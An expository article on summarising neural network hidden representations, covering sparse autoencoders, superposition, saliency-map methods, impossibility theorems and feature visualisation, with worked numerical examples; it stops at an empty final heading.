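# Summarising a neural network's hidden representations in a single explanation

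## Hidden representations and what a single explanation of them must do

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights set in training, to produce a new list of numbers. This list, or vector, is the layer's activation for that input, also known as its hidden representation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, but there are a great many of them to interpret. Activations differ between layers, between inputs, and between networks, even those trained on the same data. Some researchers therefore try to summarise all these vectors in a single explanation. It may be a direction that marks a concept at every layer, a list of features that applies to several layers or networks, or a description in ordinary language.

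The reasons for wanting a single explanation are mostly practical. An auditor looking for a dangerous capability would rather check one list of features than one list per layer, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, name the discovery of hidden capabilities and greater accountability among the benefits of seeing inside these systems. Making many lists also takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 such lists, for three of its language models, and this took over a fifth of the computing power that went into training OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Someone then has to label the entries, and a label is more useful if it still holds at the next layer. Researchers also want to compare networks so that they don't have to study each one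 separately. Many of their findings come from small models, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that these findings carry over to unexamined models only if those models have the same features.

### One sentence, 52 vectors

Take the sentence "The dog barked." and a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The transformer first cuts the text into tokens, here the three words and the full stop. Suppose that it has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers, as the smallest version of GPT-2 does. A lookup table supplies the starting vector, so "dog" starts with the same 768 numbers in every sentence (leaving aside an adjustment for its position). Every layer then adds two things to each token's vector. The attention step brings in information from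 other tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms the token's vector on its own. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention step added and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward step added.

Each token thus has 13 vectors, one at the start and one after every layer. The sentence has 52 vectors, containing 39,936 numbers in total. Recording the separate additions as well gives 96 more vectors. Changing "barked" to "slept" leaves the vectors for "The" and "dog" unchanged, because in a GPT-style network a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The change alters all 13 vectors for the replaced word and 12 of the 13 for the full stop.

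The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a direction written at layer 2 may still be present at layer 9. This gives some hope that one explanation could cover all layers. It also means that someone who analyses each layer separately can find the same direction repeatedly.

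The same paper also infers that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If an engineer rotated the stream and made matching rotations to every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network would behave exactly as before, but its activation values would change. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing without sharing any activation values, so an explanation that covers both has to refer to something other than coordinate positions.

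### Features as directions, and too many of them

The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

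$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input $x$. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. They also list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

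The formula makes the definition of a feature look more settled than it is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. They objected to the first because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Most people would share that intuition, but it is hard to turn into a test, as the arithmetic further on will show.

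A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles is far larger and grows exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. The features can then interfere with one another, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of the others. This interference is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are rarely present together.

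Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

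Shi and colleagues show this trade-off in an even smaller case, where two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 means that only the second is, and 0 means that neither or both are. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 10,000, and a decoder that reads positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

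Their three-feature example, in which the feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, is more troubling. A simple decoder recovers any one feature perfectly when it occurs alone. But if all three are equally strong, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, as if none were present. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, even one that knows the directions exactly.

Researchers do not yet know how far superposition describes large language models. It was first proposed to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this could also have other causes. For example, if two features have directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

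### The sparse autoencoder

In a toy network the researcher can read the feature directions off the weights. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so it has to come from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions and rebuilds the activation from them. In its basic form it has an encoder and a decoder,

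$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}},$$

and training adjusts both to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations,

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ that is perhaps eight times as long. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and in a well-trained SAE most entries of $z$ are zero for any given input. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are directions in activation space that together form the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. A latent may or may not match a feature that the network uses. People usually label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, or have a language model do so.

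The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Penalising the *number* of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but that number does not respond to small changes in $z$, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the coefficients, which does respond. However, the SAE could reduce this sum a hundredfold without changing the reconstruction by making every coefficient a hundred times smaller and every column a hundred times longer. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

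The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. If the only activations were (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and a dictionary recovered just the first number of each, the squared error would be 16 out of 25 and the explained variance 0.36. For scale, Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which reached at least 0.65.

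### Two exact answers for one activation

Suppose that an activation consists of the two numbers (3, 4). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and writes the activation as

$$(3,4) = 3\cdot(1,0) + 4\cdot(0,1).$$

Another contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, and writes

$$(3,4) = 5\cdot(0.6,0.8).$$

Both reconstructions are exact, so no measure of reconstruction error can distinguish them. The sparsity penalty can, because the coefficients add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, which gives the second a lower loss. If the designer had penalised the sum of the squares instead, the two would have tied, since 9 + 16 = 25. The explanation therefore depends on the designer's choice of penalty as well as on the data.

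More data helps only up to a point. Suppose we add the activations (3, 0) and (0, 4), which show that the two numbers can vary separately. The direction (0.6, 0.8) cannot rebuild either of them on its own, while the dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds all three activations with a total penalty of 3 + 4 + 7 = 14. But a dictionary with room for a third entry can also hold (0.6, 0.8), which lowers the total to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. If the first number records "cat" and the second "car", the dictionary with the lowest penalty has a separate latent for "cat plus car", which we would intuitively call a mixture. The network may really treat the combination as a thing of its own, or the latent may be there only because it lowers the penalty by two. We cannot tell which from the activations alone.

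This is an identifiability problem. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data and meets the standard of validity, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning is identifiable under certain conditions, for example if the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that the activations of large language models probably violate that condition, and advise researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

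The choice of criterion predates SAEs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) sorted an image classifier's activations into a few groups that a person could take in at a glance. It argued that the right grouping depends on the purpose. Groups meant to show what the network detected should reproduce the activations, while groups meant to show what would change its behaviour should reproduce the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation. The two purposes can produce different groups for the same image.

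### What "single" and "universal" can mean

A single explanation may be meant to cover several layers, inputs or networks, and success with one of these implies little about the others. The groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied to a single image and had to be recomputed for the next. The article suggested that "globally" meaningful directions, if found, would help with many images at once and with comparing models. An ordinary SAE supplies such directions. Its dictionary applies to every input but describes only one layer of one network, so our 12-layer transformer would need 12 SAEs. A crosscoder goes further by reconstructing the activations of several layers or networks from one set of latents. Its dictionary may still have millions of entries, and each input has its own combination of them, so it is not a single short explanation.

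"Universal" is more ambiguous, because people use it for claims of different strength. Sometimes they mean that a method works on any network. SAEs are close to universal in this sense, whether or not the dictionaries they produce resemble one another. More often people mean that the same features recur in separately trained networks. Barez and colleagues divide this claim into a weak form, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms but may represent them differently, and a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They consider the weak form better supported. People also use "universal" for the claim that some rule translates one system's concepts into another's.

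The two-number example shows how recurrence and translation differ from sharing vectors. Suppose a second network is a copy of the first, with its activations and the weights that use them rotated by 90 degrees. Where the first network has (3, 4), the second has (−4, 3). Every feature recurs, and one rotation translates all of them. But copying a direction unchanged would mislead, because (0, 1) stands for "car" in the first network and "cat" in the second. If a third network had only represented "cat plus car" as a unit, someone could translate the combination into it, but "cat" alone would have no counterpart there.

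### Four questions for any proposed explanation

Four questions apply to every attempt at a single explanation. Does it fit the activations? Does repeating the analysis produce the same explanation? How many layers, inputs and networks does it cover? If someone changes the thing it names, does the network's behaviour change as predicted? The first, second and fourth correspond to completeness, stability and causal validity in the evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues. The third, coverage, matters especially here because calling an explanation "single" implies that it applies broadly.

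Fit is the easiest to measure and to overrate. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found only three of the 3,200 true directions. The task was possible, since another design recovered nearly all of them in the same setting, but no one could have told from the explained variance of the first two how badly they had done. For a real language model, we have no list of true directions to check against.

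Stability means that the result stays the same under changes that should not matter, especially a change of seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights of a training run. The usual test is to train the SAE several times with different seeds, match the latents of each pair of runs by the angle between their directions, and measure how well the matched latents agree. SAEs often do poorly on this test. A stable result can still be wrong. In the example above, every run might learn the same latent for "cat plus car" because the same penalty rewards it every time.

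An explanation that covers several layers or networks needs to be clear about exactly what stays the same across them. A label may apply at several layers even though the direction it describes changes from one layer to the next, or a direction may stay the same while its effect on the output changes. A dictionary shared by two networks may fit both and still contain many latents that only one of them uses.

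An explanation can also be tested by intervention. If a latent stands for "animal", removing it from the vector for "dog" should make the network less likely to continue with "barked", without affecting its grammar. Strengthening the latent in another sentence should make the network more likely to mention animals. Barez and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence: that removing the component disrupts the behaviour, that the component alone can produce it, and that other behaviours stay the same.

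Such tests can overturn a ranking based on fit. In a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues summarise, the direction along which activations varied most at one point in a network had no effect on the output after the first token. A standard SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while a version trained to preserve the network's output used two. A successful intervention does not show that an explanation is unique either. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several structures in the network that are involved in refusal.

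## Saliency maps and attempts to merge them across layers

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, so the scores form a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, they are usually tokens. Saliency maps are attractive because each prediction gets a single map, whether the network has 12 layers or 100. However, the simplest maps leave out everything between the input and the output. Later methods compute maps at hidden layers and merge them, which comes closer to summarising the network's hidden representations in a single explanation.

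### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The gradient map is the derivative of the network's score for one class, $S$, with respect to the input $x$:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry in a gradient map is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. Neural networks are not linear, so the effect of a small change may reveal little about the effect of a large one. For example, $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the map's only entry is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

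Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline $b$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 S_i'\bigl(b+t\,(x-b)\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $S_i'$ is the derivative of $S$ with respect to that pixel.

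In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(2) = (2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2t)\,dt = 2\times\tfrac12 = 1.$$

This equals $f(2) - f(0)$. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the baseline. If we start from 1 instead of 0, the function is flat along the whole path and the score is 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and cite work showing that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

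Both methods are correct here. Nudging $x$ away from 2 doesn't change the output, and the output is 1 higher at $x = 2$ than at $x = 0$. The mistake is to read either number as "how important $x$ is".

### The randomisation test

Researchers often judged early saliency maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this was risky, because an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps. The paper therefore proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

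The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, both one layer at a time and cumulatively from the output layer down, and recomputed the map. The second test shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In both tests, a useful method should give a very different map. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

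When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, gradient maps changed substantially, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. With signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline probably remained because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the input (minus the baseline), which carries the shapes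 in the image into the map.

Researchers still use the test, mostly as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report at least one of its two versions, but stress that a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a method that coloured pixels by some arbitrary function of the weights would pass the first version, and probably the second. They also treat a pass as evidence about one implementation on one architecture and dataset, rather than a property of the method's formula, although their own summary table lists integrated gradients as a pass without these qualifications.

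Guided backpropagation is also still in use, despite failing the randomisation test. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used it as a baseline for new methods on VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. It scored 0.88 on whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, compared with 0.80 for integrated gradients. A map that mostly traces outlines could score well on this measure without reflecting how the network works, so the randomisation test is still needed even when a method locates objects well.

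### When methods disagree

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods for explaining a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. The gradient map gave most weight to the "diabetes pedigree function", a measure of family history. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, ranked glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, both counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes. Disagreement was also common in a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

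They reply to this "disagreement problem" that the methods often compute different quantities. They count a disagreement as evidence about the network only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of removing a feature, the same path and the same perturbations. Before reporting a disagreement, researchers should also check that both methods explain the same output and that approximation error is small. This seems right, and it fully accounts for the scores of 0 and 1 in the saturation example, but the person reading the diabetes explanations still has to decide which quantity to use.

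Experiments do not settle that choice cleanly. A common test deletes the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports such tests on seven saliency methods for a breast MRI classifier. When deleted patches were replaced with a very dark value, the best method scored 0.346 and random deletion 0.355, where lower is better. When the network was instead stopped from attending to the deleted patches, the best method scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512. The type of deletion also changed which of the two leading methods came first. The classifier was right on only 57% of test cases, so the exact numbers may not carry over to more accurate classifiers, but any such test still requires choosing how to delete patches.

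### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether saliency scores can answer a specific question: how does the output respond if one feature changes and the others stay the same? A bank customer might ask this about income and a loan decision. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Write $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ for the score of feature $j$ of input $x$ under model $f$, where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the method draws its baseline. The method is complete if

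$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would for $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Now fix an input $x$, a feature $j$, a baseline distribution $\mu$ and an interval $I = [x_j-\delta,\,x_j+\delta]$ with $\delta>0$. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two ways in which the output might vary as feature $j$ moves through $I$, for example rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

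- Some open interval contains $I$ and consists entirely of values that the feature can take. The baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of this interval that lies outside $I$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For $g_0$ and $g_1$ alike, it includes every model that follows that behaviour whenever feature $j$ is in $I$, whatever the other features are, and that is a continuous function with two linear pieces elsewhere.

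Suppose that someone uses the scores alone to decide between $g_0$ and $g_1$, by any rule they like. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models in the class that follow $g_0$ around $x$, and sensitivity the same for $g_1$. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the model achieves exactly 1.

The one-feature example shows the idea behind the proof. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness fixes the score at $f(2)-f(0)$. The functions $\min(1,x)$, $x/2$ and $\min(2x,\,3-x)$ all go from 0 to 1 between these points, so all three get a score of 1. But around $x=2$ the first is flat, the second rises and the third falls, so the gradient distinguishes them, with values of 0, ½ and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for differentiable models, the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive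 to small enough changes in a feature.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties, making disagreement unavoidable. It does not apply to the gradient. It is also more worrying than they describe, because methods can agree and still not answer the user's question. In the example above, all complete methods with the same baseline give the same answer, but you can't tell from that answer whether raising $x$ would help.

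The theorem is about the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image features were single pixels, which may be an unusually hard case.

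They suggest a more direct method: changing the feature many times and observing the output. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is slow, but it can show whether the output depends on the feature.

It is also difficult to cover several networks with one set of scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on the first and another on the second, and no single ranking can be faithful to both. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models, which gives a stable ranking that may not describe any of them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds a related gap between different types of accurate model across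 24 datasets, and proves that more data and better training cannot remove it if the true relationship involves an interaction between features.

### Averaging maps from several layers

The same calculations also work on hidden layers, which we have barely discussed so far. We can treat a hidden activation as the input to the rest of the network and score its entries. In many image classifiers, hidden activations keep the layout of the picture at a lower resolution, so we can enlarge the scores into a heatmap over the picture.

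Zimmermann and Loho compare saliency maps from two layers of VGG16 using LayerCAM, which multiplies activations by their gradients. The layer 2 map pointed to the object more accurately (0.86 against 0.80), while the layer 14 map did better in a pixel-replacement test and was about half as sensitive to small changes in the input. Since neither layer was better on every measure, it is natural to combine their maps.

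Attention rollout is a simple way to merge attention across a transformer's layers. It multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each part of the input reaches the last layer. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI tests, it scored 0.413 for deletion, compared with 0.407 for the last layer's attention alone, which suggests that including the earlier layers didn't help.

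Deep Integrated Explanations, by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, extends integrated gradients to hidden layers. For a convolutional network, the method starts from a baseline $b^l$ at layer $l$ (the lowest activation in each channel, a channel being the grid of activations that one filter produces). It moves in a straight line to the actual activation $h^l$, multiplies the activation by its gradient at each of ten steps, and adds up the results. With $r_t = b^l + t(h^l-b^l)$ and $f^l$ for the part of the network after layer $l$,

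$$m^l = \psi\!\left(\int_0^1 \bigl(r_t\circ\nabla f^l(r_t)\bigr)\circ(h^l-b^l)\,dt\right), \qquad m = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} m^l.$$

Here $\circ$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\psi$ averages over the channels and resizes the result to fit the image. The final map $m$ is the plain average over a set of layers $S$. For vision transformers, the method works on attention weights instead.

Despite the name, the best versions use only the last two or three layers. Barkan and colleagues tested them on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. In one test, they blackened pixels from least to most important and measured how long the network kept its original answer, so higher scores are better. On ResNet101, the score was 55.5 with the last layer alone, 56.3 with two layers and 57.1 with three. Integrated gradients on the input scored 45.7, so most of the improvement over that method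 came from using the last hidden layer and its activations rather than from merging layers. In the reverse test, they blackened the most important pixels first, so lower scores are better, and adding the third layer worsened the score from 15.7 to 17.1. The three-layer version passed both randomisation tests on VGG-19, a relative of VGG16.

We also cannot tell from the average which layer made a region score highly. Multiplying by the activation breaks completeness, so the maps no longer add up to a known difference in output, and the formula does not put the layers on a common scale.

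### Relevance along paths through the network

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, address both problems by keeping track of routes. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. A path takes one neuron $n_l$ from every layer, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer $L$). Its relevance is the product of the shares along the way:

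$$R(n_0,\dots,n_L) = R(n_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1}\mid n_l).$$

The relevance of all paths adds up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons, in one layer or several, is the total relevance of the paths that pass through it. Relevance follows the rules of probability, except that it can be negative.

Suppose an output gets 70% of its relevance from hidden neuron A and 30% from B. A gets 90% of its share from the first input and 10% from the second, while B gets 20% and 80%. The four paths from input to output then have relevance 0.63, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.24. An ordinary saliency map would add these up by input, giving 0.69 for the first and 0.31 for the second. It would give the same totals if A and B had each drawn 69% from the first input, although the network would be using its hidden neurons quite differently.

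To test the scores, Xiong and colleagues removed groups of neurons and recorded the effect on the output. For groups A and B in different layers, the quantity of interest is the effect of removing A plus the effect of removing B, minus the effect of removing both. This isolates what depends on the two together. They then measured how well the relevance scores correlated with it in a small network for handwritten digits and in VGG16:

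| Score | Digits: pairs of neurons | Digits: triples including a pixel | VGG16: pairs of channels | VGG16: pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance along paths | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of each layer's separate relevance | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing the whole set | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

This is better causal evidence than most saliency methods have, because it compares the scores with interventions on the hidden neurons. The result for pairs in the small network is impressive. But the correlation falls to about 0.5 or less in VGG16, and the method only modestly outperforms the simpler scores for clusters of activations. None of the scores it was compared with was designed to measure interactions between layers, so they are weak baselines.

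Another experiment shows why the fixed total matters. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. Normalised relevance peaked at step 80. Without normalisation, the scores for the early steps exploded because they had passed through more layers. Normalisation makes shares comparable between layers, but removing neurons with equal shares need not have equal effects. The method can in principle handle any architecture, including one with a residual stream, but the experiments did not include a transformer.

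### Which inputs mattered, and what the hidden vectors represent

At best, a saliency map shows which parts of one input mattered to one output, relative to a stated baseline. If a language model continues "The dog" with "barked", a map might show that "dog" mattered much more than "The". It would not show whether the vector for "dog" represented an animal, a pet or just a word that often comes before "barked". Sarpong and Commey exclude research on a network's internal mechanisms from their survey because it is about what the model computes rather than which features mattered for a prediction.

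Gradient maps and integrated gradients have this limit by construction, because they depend only on how the output varies with the input. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get identical maps, even if their hidden vectors differ. For example, the rotated copy described earlier, with (−4, 3) where the original has (3, 4), would have the same saliency map as the original for every input.

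Path relevance refers to the inside of the network, but it identifies hidden neurons by position and doesn't show what they represent. For a photograph of a bird, Xiong and colleagues found the most relevant pair of channels in layers 26 and 28 of VGG16, and a heatmap of their joint relevance centred on the bird's head. To show what each channel responds to, they had to add ImageNet images in which that channel was especially relevant. Selecting such images is a separate technique with similar aims to feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to activate a chosen part of the network.

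## Feature visualisation and maps of a whole layer

Feature visualisation uses gradients to build a new image that strongly activates a chosen unit, whereas saliency maps score the parts of an existing image. The new image describes the unit rather than its response to one photograph, so it is a better candidate for summarising hidden representations. Researchers have also arranged these images into overviews of a layer or a whole network.

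### Activation maximisation

Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation for the image $x$. The unit may be a single neuron, a class score or a whole channel, in which case $a$ is the average over all positions in the image. Activation maximisation searches for the image with the highest $a(x)$. A widely used recipe comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. The search starts from random noise, calculates how $a$ would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

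$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(x_t).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps.

Without further restrictions, this usually produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Designers therefore subtract a penalty, known as a regulariser:

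$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

The penalty $R$ might measure the differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages noise, but it also discourages real edges.

Random transformations also help. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Moving the image by a few pixels tends to remove the effect of fine noise but leaves a shape such as an ear recognisable. A third approach uses a separate model to restrict the search to realistic images. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the other model. In every case the picture depends on an assumption about what images should look like, much as an SAE's latents depend on its sparsity penalty.

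### What one optimum hides

Suppose that a unit computes

$$a(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,\;0.9\,x_2),$$

where $x_1$ measures how much an image looks like a cat, $x_2$ how much it looks like a car, and both lie between 0 and 1. The highest possible activation is 1, and it requires $x_1 = 1$. A slight penalty on the size of the inputs removes anything that doesn't help, so the picture is (1, 0), a cat. Nothing in it suggests that a car alone, (0, 1), would activate the unit to 0.9.

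Restarting the search from a different point can reveal the car. From (0.2, 0.6), the second term is larger (0.54 against 0.2), so the search raises $x_2$ to 1 and stops there, because a small increase in $x_1$ would not change the activation. If the starting points are spread evenly over all possible values, 55% of them lead to the cat and 45% to the car. But a researcher who keeps only the picture with the highest activation will always discard the car.

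*Feature Visualization* includes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cats, foxes and cars. It found such mixtures by optimising several images together and rewarding them for being different. In another case, a single image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads, while the varied images suggested that it mostly detected fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar texture, supported the second reading. However, the reward can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

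### What a single picture can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked how well someone could use a unit's visualisation to predict its activation for a new image. They assumed that the visualisation gives the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and the activations themselves. For the cat-and-car unit, the highest activation is 1, at (1, 0), and the lowest is 0, at (0, 0). A unit that computes $x_1$ alone has the same visualisation if we again prefer the smallest inputs. But for a car, the cat-and-car unit's activation is 0.9 and the other unit's is 0.

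On a scale from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 for the activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions known to be monotonic. No reading can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

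Even if the unit is known to be linear, its minimum and maximum are not enough to predict its other outputs when it has more than one input. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Exact prediction is possible for a linear function of a single input, but an image classifier is nonlinear and has many inputs.

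Like the impossibility theorem for saliency maps, this result is about the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to predict, and several varied pictures contain more information than one maximum and one minimum.

### Tests on trained networks

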